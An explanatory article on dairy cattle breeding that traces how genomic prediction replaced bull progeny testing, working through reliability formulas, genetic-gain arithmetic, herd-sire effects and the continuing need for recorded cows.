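# The decline of dairy progeny testing, and why breeders still need recorded cows

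## What was a progeny test, and how does a genomic prediction differ from it?

A progeny test is an organised trial in which breeders judge a male animal by his first offspring before they use him widely. Dairy breeders chose their bulls this way for about sixty years. A breeding company mated a young bull to a limited number of cows, waited until his daughters were giving milk, compared them with other cows, and then decided whether to sell his semen in quantity. Since 2009, breeders in several countries have had an alternative called genomic prediction, which estimates a bull's merit while he is still a calf, using his DNA and the DNA and milk records of many other cattle.

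Breeders choose bulls carefully because one bull can father so many cows. Boichard (2019), in *Development of dairy breeding programmes*, puts a cow's output at about 0.4 daughters a year. A bull produces tens of thousands of doses of semen in a few months, and the doses can be kept frozen for years. Once artificial insemination had spread in the middle of the twentieth century, a company could ship those doses to distant herds, so a good or bad choice of bull affected a great many cows.

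### Why breeders cannot judge a bull on his own milk

The obvious way to judge an animal is to measure it. A measured trait, such as a weight, a milk yield or a case of mastitis (inflammation of the udder), is a phenotype, and it mixes what the animal inherited with everything else that happened to it. Van der Werf, in *Principles of Estimation of Breeding Values*, a teaching chapter, writes the mixture as

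P = A + E

Here P is the phenotype, expressed as a deviation from the average of comparable animals. A is the breeding value, the genetic merit for the trait that the animal can pass on. E is everything else, including feed, weather, illness, luck, and the effects of gene combinations that do not pass intact to offspring. Nobody can observe A in a single animal, but geneticists can estimate how much of the variation in P across a population comes from variation in A. This share is the heritability, h².

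Van der Werf gives the example of five bulls weighed at a year old, with a heritability of 0.32 for weight. The heaviest is 14 kg above the average, so his estimated breeding value is 0.32 × 14, or about +4.5 kg. Because the example is invented, it can also give the true breeding values. The heaviest bull's is only +3 kg. The best bull's is +7 kg, but he weighed just 6 kg more than average, so his estimate is +1.9 kg. Selection on such estimates picks the wrong individual quite often, but it still improves the herd because heavier bulls have better genes on average.

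A bull has a phenotype of his own to start from for weight, but none for milk. Weigel, VanRaden and colleagues note in *A 100-Year Review* that virtually all the traits dairy breeders care about are sex-limited, meaning only one sex expresses them. Boichard's list of these traits includes milk production, female fertility, udder health and ease of calving.

A breeder can estimate a bull's breeding value by averaging his parents' estimated breeding values. The accuracy of such an estimate is the correlation between estimated and true breeding values. Van der Werf calculates that a sire known with an accuracy of 0.9 and a dam known with an accuracy of 0.5 give an accuracy of 0.51 for their son. Dairy breeders usually quote the square of accuracy, called reliability, which here is only 0.26. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so even perfect knowledge of both parents would leave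 the son's reliability at 0.5, and two full brothers with very different genes get the same parent average.

Measuring a bull's daughters gets around this. Groen Kennisnet's *Effect of additional information on the accuracy*, a Dutch textbook page, explains that each offspring receives half of the bull's genes and that each may receive a slightly different half. One daughter is therefore a noisy sample of her father, but the average of many daughters born to ordinary cows is close to half his breeding value.

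### From the first matings to a result

A US bull entered the test at about one year of age, according to *Genomic Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Wiggans, Cole and colleagues, 2017). The company collected his semen and sent it out for "sampling matings" on commercial farms that already recorded their cows. The test then depended on farmers using the semen promptly, according to *Overview of Progeny-Test Programs of Artificial-Insemination Organizations in the United States* (Norman, Powell and colleagues, 2001). Every daughter also needed a unique identity from birth and a known pedigree in a database, and she had to live long enough for someone to record her first lactation, the milking period after her first calving. Holstein bulls that entered US tests in the early 1990s averaged 61 such daughters, in 44 herds across 11 states.

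The spread of daughters over herds mattered as much as their number, because a farm that feeds its cows well makes every bull's daughters look good. The remedy is to compare animals with their herdmates. In Van der Werf's example of two bulls, Bert weighs 330 kg in a herd that averages 300 kg, and John weighs 300 kg in a herd that averages 260 kg. John is lighter but has the higher estimated breeding value for weight, +12 against +9 at a heritability of 0.30, because he exceeds his herd's average by more. Evaluation centres, which turn records into published breeding values, correct for herd, season, age and family at the same time, using a statistical method called best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP).

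The wait was unavoidable because a bull's daughters had to be born, mature and produce milk before they could be used to evaluate him. If he was first mated when he was a little over one, his daughters were born around his second birthday. They had their own first calves about two years later, when he was four, and a standard lactation lasts 305 days. Boichard gives a bull's age at his first daughter-based evaluation as five years. If he did well, he was then used widely, and he was eight by the time this second, larger group of daughters began to reproduce.

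During those years the company housed the bull, stored his semen and paid for the test. Boichard estimates the cost at €40,000 to €50,000 a bull. In the large breeds, companies typically kept the best tenth, so each bull that reached the market had cost around €500,000, including the cost of the nine that were rejected. In many programmes, about 10% of inseminations used semen from bulls under test. The rest used semen from proven bulls, whose evaluations already included their daughters' records.

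The data for all this came from milk recording, the regular measurement of individual cows on working farms. In the United States, a technician usually visits each month to weigh and sample each cow's milk. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), a non-profit, keeps the national database. It also calculates and distributes the US evaluations, according to *CDCB Overview and System* (Carrillo, 2026). Interbull compares bulls across countries and tests the national evaluations. ICAR's *Interbull Sub Committee* traces it to a 1983 joint venture between ICAR, the international body for animal recording, and two partner organisations.

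### How reliability grows with the number of daughters

A short calculation gives the reliability that a group of daughters provides. Suppose a bull has n daughters, each from a different and unrelated cow, each with one record and each compared fairly with her herdmates. Every daughter carries half of her father's breeding value. Measured as variance, that makes the father responsible for h²/4 of the differences between cows. The remaining 1 − h²/4 is noise as far as he is concerned: the mother's contribution, the random draw of genes, and the environment. Averaging over n daughters divides the noise by n, so the reliability is

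(h²/4) ÷ [h²/4 + (1 − h²/4)/n]

which simplifies to

n / (n + k), where k = (4 − h²) / h²

Gonzalez-Recio, Coffey and Pryce (2015), in *On the value of the phenotypes in the genomic era*, use the same relation to examine the value of one more record. The constant k is the number of daughters at which reliability reaches one half.

For a trait with a heritability of 0.30, k is 3.7 / 0.30, or 12.3, so a test with 80 daughters has a reliability of 80 / (80 + 12.3), or about 0.87. At a heritability of 0.05, k rises to 79, and the reliability with 80 daughters falls to 80 / (80 + 79), or about 0.50.

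| Daughters | Reliability at h² = 0.30 | Reliability at h² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 80 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Both heritabilities are realistic. The Canadian Dairy Network's *Heritability Estimates Used for Genetic Evaluation in Canada* (2021) lists 28% for milk yield in Holsteins, 12% for mastitis resistance and 4% for daughter fertility. A test large enough to estimate a bull's merit for milk accurately therefore left his merit for fertility half unknown. Boichard reports that many programmes used 80 to 150 daughters per bull, and that the Nordic countries, which put more weight on fertility and disease, used more. Small regional breeds used only 30 to 50, since larger groups would have left them with too few tested bulls to choose from.

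Everyone faced that last problem to some degree, because recorded cows were limited and testing one bull with more daughters left fewer for the others. Norman and colleagues cite a Canadian calculation in which the breed improved fastest with 57 to 61 daughters per bull, while the seller's net return from semen peaked at 95 to 105.

Reliability is easier to interpret when converted to litres of milk. Gonzalez-Recio and colleagues take the standard deviation of breeding values for milk in Australia to be 445 litres. With only the parent average described above, which has a reliability of 0.26, a bull's estimate has a standard error of about 380 litres. Records from 80 daughters raise the reliability to 0.87 and reduce the standard error to about 160 litres. The progeny test therefore cut the uncertainty by more than half, although the bull's true breeding value remained unknown.

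Evaluation centres adapt the formula to their own statistical models. *Derivation, Calculation, and Use of National Animal Model Information* (VanRaden and Wiggans, 1991) derives the version for the US Department of Agriculture, which also corrects for the merit of the cows that a bull was mated to. This correction removes some of the noise, and k becomes (4 − 2h²) / h², which is 14 at a heritability of 0.25. The paper also introduces the daughter equivalent, a unit equal to the information that one standard daughter with one record adds. Centres can use it to express evidence from parents, or from any other source, as an equivalent number of daughters.

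### Genomic prediction in three steps

Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001) proposed the method in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, several years before anyone could apply it to cattle at a reasonable price. It depends on markers, also called SNPs, which are single positions in the DNA where animals of a breed differ. Most markers have two versions, so an animal carries zero, one or two copies of the one chosen for counting. Its genotype is the list of those counts. According to Wiggans and colleagues, the first commercial chip suited to the method went on sale in December 2007 and read 54,001 markers at once.

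Genomic prediction starts with a reference population, a set of animals that have both genotypes and records. In the large breeds, progeny testing had already produced much of it. Companies held frozen semen from thousands of tested bulls, which supplied the DNA, and the average performance of each bull's daughters, corrected for herd and season, could serve as his phenotype. Boichard points out that this is why the first genomic evaluations cost little more than the genotyping. Farmers and breeding companies had already spent decades collecting the daughters' records, which were the expensive part.

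Next, a computer estimates each marker's effect, which is how much the trait changes, on average, with each extra copy when the other markers stay the same. There are far too many markers to estimate each effect separately from the records. Meuwissen and colleagues simulated the problem with about 50,000 effects, each belonging to a short block of neighbouring markers. Ordinary least squares could not estimate them all together. Keeping only the largest effects exaggerated them, and the predictions for the next generation had an accuracy of 0.32. BLUP, which keeps every effect in the model and pulls each one towards zero, reached 0.73. A Bayesian method that allowed some stretches of chromosome to matter more than others reached 0.85. The reliabilities, which are the squares of these accuracies, are about 0.10, 0.53 and 0.72.

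A marker effect is a statistical quantity. The marker itself usually does nothing to the cow, but it is informative because animals tend to inherit it together with a nearby gene that does. Wiggans and colleagues found that most effects were small and spread across all the chromosomes. One of the few large effects is on chromosome 14, close to DGAT1, a gene that affects milk and fat.

Finally, a laboratory genotypes a newborn calf, and the evaluation centre multiplies each of his marker counts by that marker's estimated effect and adds up the results. For example, suppose an imaginary breed has three markers for milk yield, and two of its calves, Otto and Bruno, are full brothers. Their predictions are in kilograms of milk per lactation, relative to an animal with a count of zero at every marker.

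| | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Predicted breeding value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of one copy | +100 kg | −60 kg | +20 kg | |
| Copies in the sire | 2 | 1 | 1 | +160 kg |
| Copies in the dam | 1 | 0 | 1 | +120 kg |
| Copies in Otto | 2 | 0 | 1 | +220 kg |
| Copies in Bruno | 1 | 1 | 1 | +60 kg |

Otto's sum is 2 × 100 + 0 × (−60) + 1 × 20 = +220. Both brothers have the same parent average, +140, but the markers distinguish them by showing which half of each parent's genes each calf received. A bull passes on half his breeding value, so Otto's daughters should give about 80 kg more per lactation than Bruno's if both bulls are mated to similar cows.

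Real evaluations do the same arithmetic on a larger scale. CDCB's *The Effect of Genomics* reports that the current US list, in use since 2024, has 69,200 markers, gene tests and other known variants. The US system also adds a term for inherited differences that the markers miss, and includes any further information from the animal's pedigree and records.

The result is available within weeks of birth. According to CDCB, a genomically tested bull can enter service at one year of age, compared with four to five years for a progeny-tested bull. The trade calls him a young bull at that stage, when he is sold on a prediction before he has any daughters in milk. Wiggans and colleagues report that in May 2016 nearly all young US Holstein bulls had official reliabilities for milk yield between 73% and 79%. By VanRaden and Wiggans's formula, which uses a constant of 14, that is as much information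 as 38 to 53 daughters would provide.

### Observed outcomes and inferred ones

Daughter equivalents put progeny tests and genomic predictions on one scale, which is often all a breeder needs to rank bulls. But the two methods use different kinds of evidence. A progeny test measures the performance of the bull's own daughters, while a genomic prediction infers how his daughters will perform from what farmers recorded in other animals.

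If the estimated effect of a marker is wrong, the genomic prediction for every calf that carries it is wrong too. Suppose the true effect of marker 1 in the imaginary breed is 60 kg a copy, not 100. The predictions for Otto and every other calf with two copies are then 80 kg too high, and a breeder who selects the highest predictions will favour those calves. Genotyping Otto again, or ten thousand more calves, would not expose the error, because their DNA reads the same whatever the marker's effect. Milk records from cows that carry the marker would reveal it. Progeny tests had errors too, but bad luck among one bull's daughters had little bearing on the next bull's result, and more daughters reduced it.

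After farmers use a young bull's semen and his daughters calve, the daughters on recorded farms supply phenotypes that enter his evaluation and eventually make him a proven bull. For a first official result, ICAR's guideline on dairy evaluation, *Section 09*, recommends a minimum equivalent to only ten effective daughters for a randomly sampled young bull. Under the progeny test, these first records came in before the company put the bull on general sale, whereas with genomic selection they come in after farmers have already bought the semen.

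## Why did breeders stop waiting for daughters, and how much progeny testing is left?

Waiting for a bull's daughters delays more than his own result. The next generation of bulls cannot be born until breeders have chosen its fathers, so a five-year test lengthens every generation. Breeders weigh that delay against the accuracy it buys with a standard formula:

yearly genetic gain = (i × r × σ) / L

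Selection intensity, i, is how far the average selected animal is above the average candidate, in standard deviations. It is 1.40 when breeders keep the best 20% and 2.06 when they keep the best 5%. Accuracy, r, is the square root of reliability, and σ is the standard deviation of true breeding values. L is the generation interval, the average age of the parents when the offspring that replace them are born.

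If breeders select the fathers of bulls equally strictly with and without a progeny test, the yearly gain from those fathers is proportional to their accuracy divided by their age when their sons are born. A tested bull with a reliability of 0.87 has an accuracy of 0.93. If he is 7.2 years old when his sons are born, the yearly gain per unit of i × σ is 0.93 / 7.2, or 0.13. A young bull with a reliability of 0.70 has an accuracy of 0.84. If he is 3.6 years old when his sons are born, the gain is 0.84 / 3.6, or 0.23. The young bull gives about 1.8 times the yearly gain because his accuracy is only a tenth lower and he is half as old when his sons are born.

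On this arithmetic, halving the interval makes up for any loss of accuracy smaller than one half, so a reliability of 0.22 would break even. The parent average is above that, at 0.26, but it was still a poor substitute for a progeny test because elite calves come from a few similar parents and their parent averages hardly differ. Breeders had too little to select on until genomic prediction could distinguish between brothers.

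### Schaeffer's calculation

Schaeffer (2006), in *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle*, worked out the consequences of genome-wide selection for Canadian Holsteins about three years before the first official genomic evaluations in the United States. A dairy population has four groups of parents, and breeders select each differently. Schaeffer multiplied selection intensity by accuracy for each group, added the four products, and divided by the sum of the four generation intervals.

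| Parents | Intensity | Accuracy, progeny test | Interval, progeny test (years) | Accuracy, genomic | Interval, genomic (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 2.06 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Fathers of cows | 1.40 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mothers of bulls | 2.42 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mothers of cows | 0.27 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |

With the progeny test, the products add up to 4.68 and the intervals to 24 years, a gain of 0.195 genetic standard deviations a year. With genomic selection, the products add up to 4.55 and the intervals to 6 years, a gain of 0.758 standard deviations a year, or 3.9 times as much. Practically all of the advantage comes from the shorter intervals. The sum of the products hardly changes because the accuracy lost on the fathers of bulls roughly equals the accuracy gained on their mothers.

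But Schaeffer's one-year intervals were too short. A bull that first gives semen at about a year old has his first calves nine months later, when he is nearly two. With two-year intervals for the first three groups, the sum is 9 years and the advantage shrinks to 2.6 times. Those figures come from a draft dated February 2006. The journal version published that August, *Strategy for applying genome-wide selection in dairy cattle* (2006), reports a more modest doubling of genetic change and a 92% fall in the cost of proving bulls.

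By the draft's figures, in Canadian dollars, testing one bull cost about $50,000, so testing 500 bulls a year cost $25 million. If 20 of them returned to service, each had cost $1.25 million. Under the genomic scheme, a company would genotype 1,000 potential mothers for $500,000 and 500 bull calves for $250,000, then buy the best 20 calves for $100,000. The total of $850,000 is 3.4% of the $25 million for progeny testing. The US industry spent a similar amount, about $30 million a year for 1,200 Holstein bulls, according to *New Technique to Tap Bulls for Breeding* (Suszkiw, 2006), a US Department of Agriculture news item.

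Schaeffer left the start-up cost of genotyping a reference population out of the comparison, and assumed that enough records existed to estimate the marker effects. But the proposal, which is the best-known argument for abandoning the progeny test, also included a plan to keep recording cows. Schaeffer wanted companies to spend part of the savings on a group of herds with about 10,000 cows in total, genotype every cow, and record more traits than ordinary farms did. Geneticists would then use the data to re-estimate the marker effects every year or two.

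### What happened to generation intervals and genetic gain

The first official US genomic evaluations came out in January 2009. *Selection Changes in the United States Due to Genomics* (Norman, Wright and colleagues, 2014) used the national database to follow the bulls that entered artificial insemination each year. It measured the bulls by net merit, an index that combines predictions for many traits into the extra lifetime profit, in dollars, that a farmer can expect from a bull's average daughter.

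| Year of entry | Bulls entering, all breeds | Average age of their sires at their birth (years) | Average net merit, Holsteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2,142 | 6.8 | $73 |
| 2008 | 2,095 | 6.8 | $195 |
| 2009 | 2,065 | 7.4 | $281 |
| 2010 | 1,917 | 7.2 | $335 |
| 2011 | 2,058 | 5.9 | $426 |
| 2012 | 2,130 | 4.8 | $511 |
| 2013 | 1,931 | 3.6 | $618 |

The average age of the bulls' sires halved in three years, as breeders began using the best bulls sooner to father the next generation. Bulls still entered service at about 16 months. Net merit rose by about $41 a year between 2005 and 2008, and by about $85 a year between 2008 and 2013.

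The first jump in merit came before generations got shorter. Net merit rose by $86 between 2008 and 2009, when the new bulls' sires were slightly older than before. The most likely cause is that companies had begun genotyping calves before choosing them, which made selection more accurate and more intense. By 2013, laboratories were genotyping 17,417 US Holstein males a year, while 1,593 Holstein bulls entered service, about one for every eleven genotyped.

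Most of the merit in the last rows of the table was predicted, because the bulls that entered in 2012 and 2013 were too young to have daughters with completed lactations by the April 2014 evaluations, from which Norman and colleagues took the values. They also warned that earlier genomic predictions had been too high, and reported that evaluation centres had changed their methods to reduce the bias. Inseminations on farms, which reflect the bulls that farmers chose, showed a smaller acceleration. The expected net merit of the resulting calves rose by about $31 a year between 2005 and 2008 and $51 a year between 2008 and 2013.

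*Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the average gain for marketed Holstein bulls was $13 a year for those entering service from 2000 to 2004, $40 for 2005 to 2009, and $85 since 2011. Gain had therefore tripled before young bulls took over, so comparing the years before and after 2009 cannot show that genomic prediction caused all of the later doubling. But the formula predicts an increase of about this size from the drop in sires' ages, which happened exactly when breeders adopted genomic prediction.

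García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that selection for traits with low heritability had also become much stronger, and that genetic trends for fertility and lifespan had risen rapidly. Such traits had the most to gain from genomic selection, since even 80 daughters gave a reliability of only about 0.50 for fertility. In France, selection on production had worsened fertility and udder health. Breeders there gave both traits much more weight from 2012, once they could select on them effectively, according to *Bilan de la sélection génomique bovine en France*, a review of fifteen years of genomic selection by Boichard, Croiseau and colleagues (2026).

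*Changes in genetic trends in US dairy cattle* (Guinan, Wiggans and colleagues, 2023) extended the American analysis to five breeds. A summary of the same title by Milk SA, a South African dairy organisation, puts the data at more than 154,000 bulls and 33 million cows born since 1975. In Holsteins and Jerseys, genetic gain had increased by up to 192% since 2009, almost tripling for the trait with the largest increase. But the breeding values of Jerseys for daughter pregnancy rate, a measure of fertility, had declined steadily since 1975, and genomic inbreeding in Holstein bulls had reached 12.7% by 2017.

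European results vary more than expected from the formula. Gholami, Wimmer and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of the Adoption of Genomic Selection Across Different Breeding Institutions*, report that progress in German Holsteins had more than doubled for all traits since 2010. In France, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared bulls born before and after genomic selection began. Yearly gain rose by 71% in Normande bulls, 50% in Montbéliarde and 33% in Holstein. The Holstein generation interval had halved, which alone would have doubled the gain. Either accuracy or intensity must have fallen, or the bulls, born no later than 2015, came too early to show the full effect.

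Breeders have already gained most of the speed they can from shorter generations, because cattle cannot reproduce much earlier. In *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle*, Cole and Null give the current US Holstein generation interval as 2.2 years and estimate that about seven generations have passed since 2009. Under progeny testing, a bull's first result took roughly as long as two of today's generations.

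### How far the organised test has shrunk

At its height, progeny testing was a large undertaking in many countries. Powell, Norman and Sanders (2003), in *Progeny Testing and Selection Intensity for Holstein Bulls in Different Countries*, examined bulls whose test results arrived in the second half of the 1990s. They counted a bull as returned to service if he had at least 200 more daughters in his home country in the years after the decision. The yearly numbers below are their totals divided by the number of years covered.

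| Country | Holstein bulls judged a year (approximate) | Daughters per bull | Bull's age at decision (months) | Returned to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,460 | 54 | 66 | 7.5% |
| Germany | 750 | 108 | 71 | 14.7% |
| France | 600 | 79 | 77 | 8.1% |
| Canada | 430 | 70 | 69 | 4.5% |
| Netherlands | 380 | 127 | 67 | 5.6% |
| New Zealand | 210 | 104 | 65 | 9.8% |
| Sweden | 90 | 144 | 75 | 5.0% |

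The differences reflect choices as well as size. Sweden required at least 15 daughters to finish a full lactation before it published a bull's result, and its bulls were among the oldest. New Zealand had large groups of daughters and the youngest bulls, probably because its cows calve in one season and many daughters start milking together.

The major US companies expanded their testing programmes over decades, from 44 Holstein bulls entering tests in 1960 to a peak of 1,373 in 1995, according to a 2001 overview by Norman and colleagues. From 1995 to 1998 they tested an average of 1,261 a year, and smaller marketing organisations tested about 250 more. In 1998 the daughters of bulls under test made up 14% of Holstein cows in their first lactation, and 55% of Holstein herds with usable records had at least one such daughter.

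Genomic prediction reduced progeny testing in the US but not the number of young bulls entering service. In 2008 companies classified 96% of entering bulls as progeny-test bulls, according to Norman and colleagues' 2014 study. By 2013 the share was 58%, and the other 42% entered as genomic bulls, for sale on their DNA predictions. Applying these shares to the totals in the table of entry years gives about 2,010 test bulls in 2008 and about 1,120 in 2013. The total number of bulls entering each year averaged 2,033, with no general decline. One practical reason companies still need many bulls, according to Cole's *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, is that very young bulls produce less semen, and of lower quality, so companies have to collect from more of them.

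Some progeny testing continues in the United States. CDCB's *Genetic Evaluation Schedules* lists interim summaries for progeny-test bulls in January, May and September 2026, between the main evaluations, but does not give the number of bulls involved.

France dropped progeny testing more decisively. Its companies had been testing a few hundred bulls a year and marketing a few dozen of them widely. Boichard and colleagues report that the companies stopped entering bulls from the three main dairy breeds in 2009, a year before French genomic evaluations became official. Daughter results for bulls already being tested arrived between 2010 and 2013. These results let French geneticists check the genomic predictions and persuaded the remaining doubters in the industry.

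Geneticists in Germany accepted that a fully tested bull's evaluation was still more accurate. Gholami and colleagues explain that breeders stopped waiting for it because the extra accuracy did not make up for the lost time. Reents and Rensing, in *Impact of genomic selection on organisational structures in milk recording and breeding*, report that in most European countries the number of new bulls put on the market fell by half or more compared with the number that had entered the progeny test. Companies could cut numbers because they no longer had to house and test ten bulls to find one worth selling.

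### Who had reasons to keep a test

Some planners recommended reducing progeny testing rather than ending it. In Ireland, the national cattle breeding federation's report *Genomic Selection in Irish dairy cattle breeding* (ICBF, 2008) compared several possible schemes. The preferred scheme would progeny-test 500 young bulls a year if costs were ignored, but 100 once they were included. The smaller test would achieve almost as much genetic gain for less money. It would also lead to less inbreeding than the most aggressive genomic scheme, under which inbreeding would accumulate about five times as fast as under the traditional test.

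A follow-up cost-benefit study by ICBF (2010) started from recommendations to test young males within the genomic scheme, keep the number of bulls high, and genotype cows to train the predictions. It found very high returns on investment in genetic improvement whichever strategy Ireland chose. On those figures the country could have afforded a progeny test, but the argument for shrinking it was that other uses of the money produced more genetic gain.

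Small breeds had a more basic reason to keep testing: they lacked the reference population needed to replace it. In the mid-1990s, the major US companies tested an average of 11 Ayrshires and 21 Guernseys a year, against 1,261 Holsteins. At that pace, building a reference population of 1,000 tested Ayrshire bulls would take about 90 years. The small breeds could not use the Holstein predictions either. Boichard and colleagues report that when a large French project tried to combine breeds, using chips with 777,000 markers, records from one breed did not improve predictions in another. This is most likely because the association between a marker and a nearby gene differs between breeds.

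Breeders of the Abondance, Tarentaise and Vosgienne, three breeds found almost only in France, used cows instead. By 2016 they had assembled reference populations that included all their artificial-insemination bulls and several thousand genotyped cows with records. The predictions are less accurate than in the large breeds, but accurate enough for breeders to do without a progeny test. Other breeders replaced the test by adding recorded animals of the same breed from abroad, as French Simmental breeders did when they pooled data with Germany in 2019.

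The American small breeds have moved more slowly. Milk SA reports that the fathers of Holstein bulls average 2.2 years old, too young to have daughters in milk. The averages are 4.3 years for Guernseys, 4.4 for Brown Swiss and 5.1 for Ayrshires. Many of those sires are old enough to have recorded daughters, so breeders may still consider daughters' results when choosing them.

### Young bulls in the market

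Organised progeny testing does not necessarily end when tested bulls lose market share, although in France the two events nearly coincided. Until 2009, tested bulls accounted for more than 80% of inseminations in the main French dairy breeds. Within three years, young bulls had replaced them.

Farmers switched so fast because the population improves while a bull waits for his daughters' results, so a proven bull has to compete with younger bulls that are better on average. American bulls that entered service in 2009 had their first daughter results around 2013. Their net merit averaged $281, while bulls entering in 2013 were predicted to average $618. A 2009 bull therefore had to be $337 better than the average for his group to equal the average newcomer. As Boichard and colleagues point out, companies had also selected the young bulls from far more candidates, so young bulls filled the top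 of the published rankings.

A farmer could reduce the risk of relying on one young bull by using several. In the Australian example, breeding values for milk have a standard deviation of 445 litres, so the standard error is about 245 litres for a young bull with a reliability of 0.70 and 160 litres for a tested bull with a reliability of 0.87. The average of five young bulls has a standard error of about 110 litres, provided their errors are independent. An error that all five share, such as a wrongly estimated marker effect, does not average out.

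Outside France, figures for market share are less exact. Reents and Rensing, who work at the German evaluation centre vit, put young bulls at more than 50% of the Holstein market in most countries and as much as 98% in some. Within a few years of 2009, most inseminations in the United States went to bulls with only genomic evaluations, according to Wiggans and Carrillo. For Canada, the trade publication The Bullvine analysed registrations from 2021 to 2023, which differ from inseminations because farmers do not register every calf. It found that 29 of the 53 most-used sires were genomic young bulls, but that they accounted for only 36.4% of registrations. If that is representative, Canadian breeders still relied more on proven bulls than French breeders did.

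Proven bulls can also remain on sale where nobody runs a progeny test, because a company can sell more of a young bull's semen once his daughters perform well. French statistics have a separate category for this second period of use. In the United States, Holstein Association USA still publishes averages for bulls that have recently received their first daughter-based results. Its April 2025 list covers bulls that entered service after October 2017.

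### Planned daughters and incidental ones

Bulls still get daughter records without a progeny test. A popular young bull may have thousands of daughters, far more than the 54 in the average American test. But those daughters result from semen sales, and nobody has planned how many each bull should have or where they should live.

Among 401 of the highest-ranked genomic Holsteins on the American list of April 2020, 59% had no official daughter-based result by December 2025, according to The Bullvine's *Captain gained 369 TPI points, Homecoming lost 414*. A bull can drop out for many reasons, including injury, poor semen, or a better bull in the same catalogue. If companies also withdraw bulls whose predictions fall as new data arrive, the bulls that do acquire daughters are a favourably biased sample of the original group.

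Progeny testing involved selection too, since companies tested only calves with good parents. But they then tried to give every bull a similar group of daughters, and bulls that turned out badly were measured as carefully as those that turned out well. Now the records come mainly from daughters of the bulls with the best predictions, because those bulls sell most. Rejected bulls seldom have daughters, so there are few records to show whether they deserved their low predictions.

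The distribution of daughters across herds has also changed. In the 1990s, a US test bull had daughters in dozens of herds. Today, a large farm may buy a lot of semen from one young bull. CDCB's *Interbull, ADSA Meeting Showcases Latest Industry Highlights* (2025) says breeding companies had reported that the predictions of some bulls were changing more than expected. Andres Legarra, a geneticist at CDCB, traced this to new bulls used heavily in a few herds.

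The cause is the herd-sire effect, which arises when one bull's daughters are treated differently from the other cows in the same herd (Tabet, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting overestimation of approximate traditional reliabilities with herd-sire interactions*). For example, a farmer who has paid a high price for semen might give the resulting heifers a better pen. Comparing the heifers with their herdmates does not remove this advantage, because the herdmates did not receive it. All of the bull's daughters in that herd have the same advantage, so adding more of them does not help to average it out.

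The reliability formula from the progeny test can show how much this matters. Suppose that the herd-sire effect accounts for a share c² of the variation between cows, and that a bull's n daughters are spread evenly over m herds. His reliability is then

(h²/4) ÷ [h²/4 + c²/m + (1 − h²/4 − c²)/n]

The new term, c²/m, shrinks only when the number of herds increases. The results below use a heritability of 0.30 and an assumed c² of 0.05.

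| Daughters | Herds | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0.86 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 800 | 4 | 0.85 |

In this example, 800 daughters in four herds provide slightly less information than 80 daughters in forty herds. A centre that treated 80 daughters in four herds as independent would publish a reliability of 0.87 instead of the correct 0.76. When daughters in other herds began to give milk, the bull's evaluation would probably change more than buyers had expected from the published reliability.

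Tabet and colleagues, including Legarra, developed a correction for these overstated reliabilities. It gives buyers a better idea of how uncertain a bull's evaluation is, but it cannot make up for the missing herds. Legarra says predictions may still change as much as before, but the changes will no longer come as a surprise. An organised test dealt with the problem earlier by sending the semen to many herds.

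Incidental daughters also produce their records late. By the time a bull sold at one year of age has daughters with completed lactations, he may have sons and grandsons in service. The delay is longer for fertility, because one of its main measures in Ireland is the interval between a cow's first and second calving. The average Irish calf is born when its sire is five years old, but a reliable fertility result for a bull takes eight to ten years, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Genomic correction*. The fertility figures for the youngest bulls therefore depended more each year on ancestors whose own merit was only predicted. ICBF responded by limiting the genomic part of the fertility index to 50%. The change lowered the overall economic index of Irish bull calves born in 2020 by an average of €78, compared with €22 for bulls born in 2018.

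## Why does a genomic prediction still need newly recorded cows?

A young bull's genomic prediction does not require records from his own daughters, but geneticists estimate the marker effects behind it from the records of a great many other cows. These estimates lose accuracy from one generation to the next, so farms need to keep adding new records even when the existing stock is large.

### How many recorded cows it takes

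Gonzalez-Recio and colleagues calculate the reliability of a genomic prediction with an approximation that Daetwyler and colleagues published in 2008:

reliability = N h² / (N h² + q)

N is the number of cows in the reference population, each with a genotype and one record, and h² is the heritability. The constant q is the number of independent chromosome segments in the breed. Parents pass on long stretches of chromosome whole, so neighbouring markers are inherited together. Breeders therefore need to use the records to estimate the effects of only q segments, far fewer than 50,000 separate markers.

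The number of segments, q, depends on how genetically varied the breed is. Gonzalez-Recio and colleagues calculate it as 2 × Ne × L. L is the length of the genome in Morgans, a unit of genetic distance, and is about 30 for cattle. Ne, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would become inbred as fast as the real one. So few bulls father the millions of Holsteins that the breed's Ne is only about 100, which makes q about 6,000.

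With 20,000 recorded cows and a heritability of 0.30, N h² is also 6,000, so the reliability is 0.50. At a heritability of 0.05, a realistic value for fertility, the same reliability requires 120,000 recorded cows.

| Recorded cows | Reliability at h² = 0.30 | Added by 1,000 more cows | Reliability at h² = 0.05 | Added by 1,000 more cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.0308 | 0.04 | 0.0076 |
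| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.0122 | 0.14 | 0.0061 |
| 50,000 | 0.71 | 0.0040 | 0.29 | 0.0041 |
| 130,000 | 0.87 | 0.0009 | 0.52 | 0.0019 |
| 500,000 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.81 | 0.0003 |

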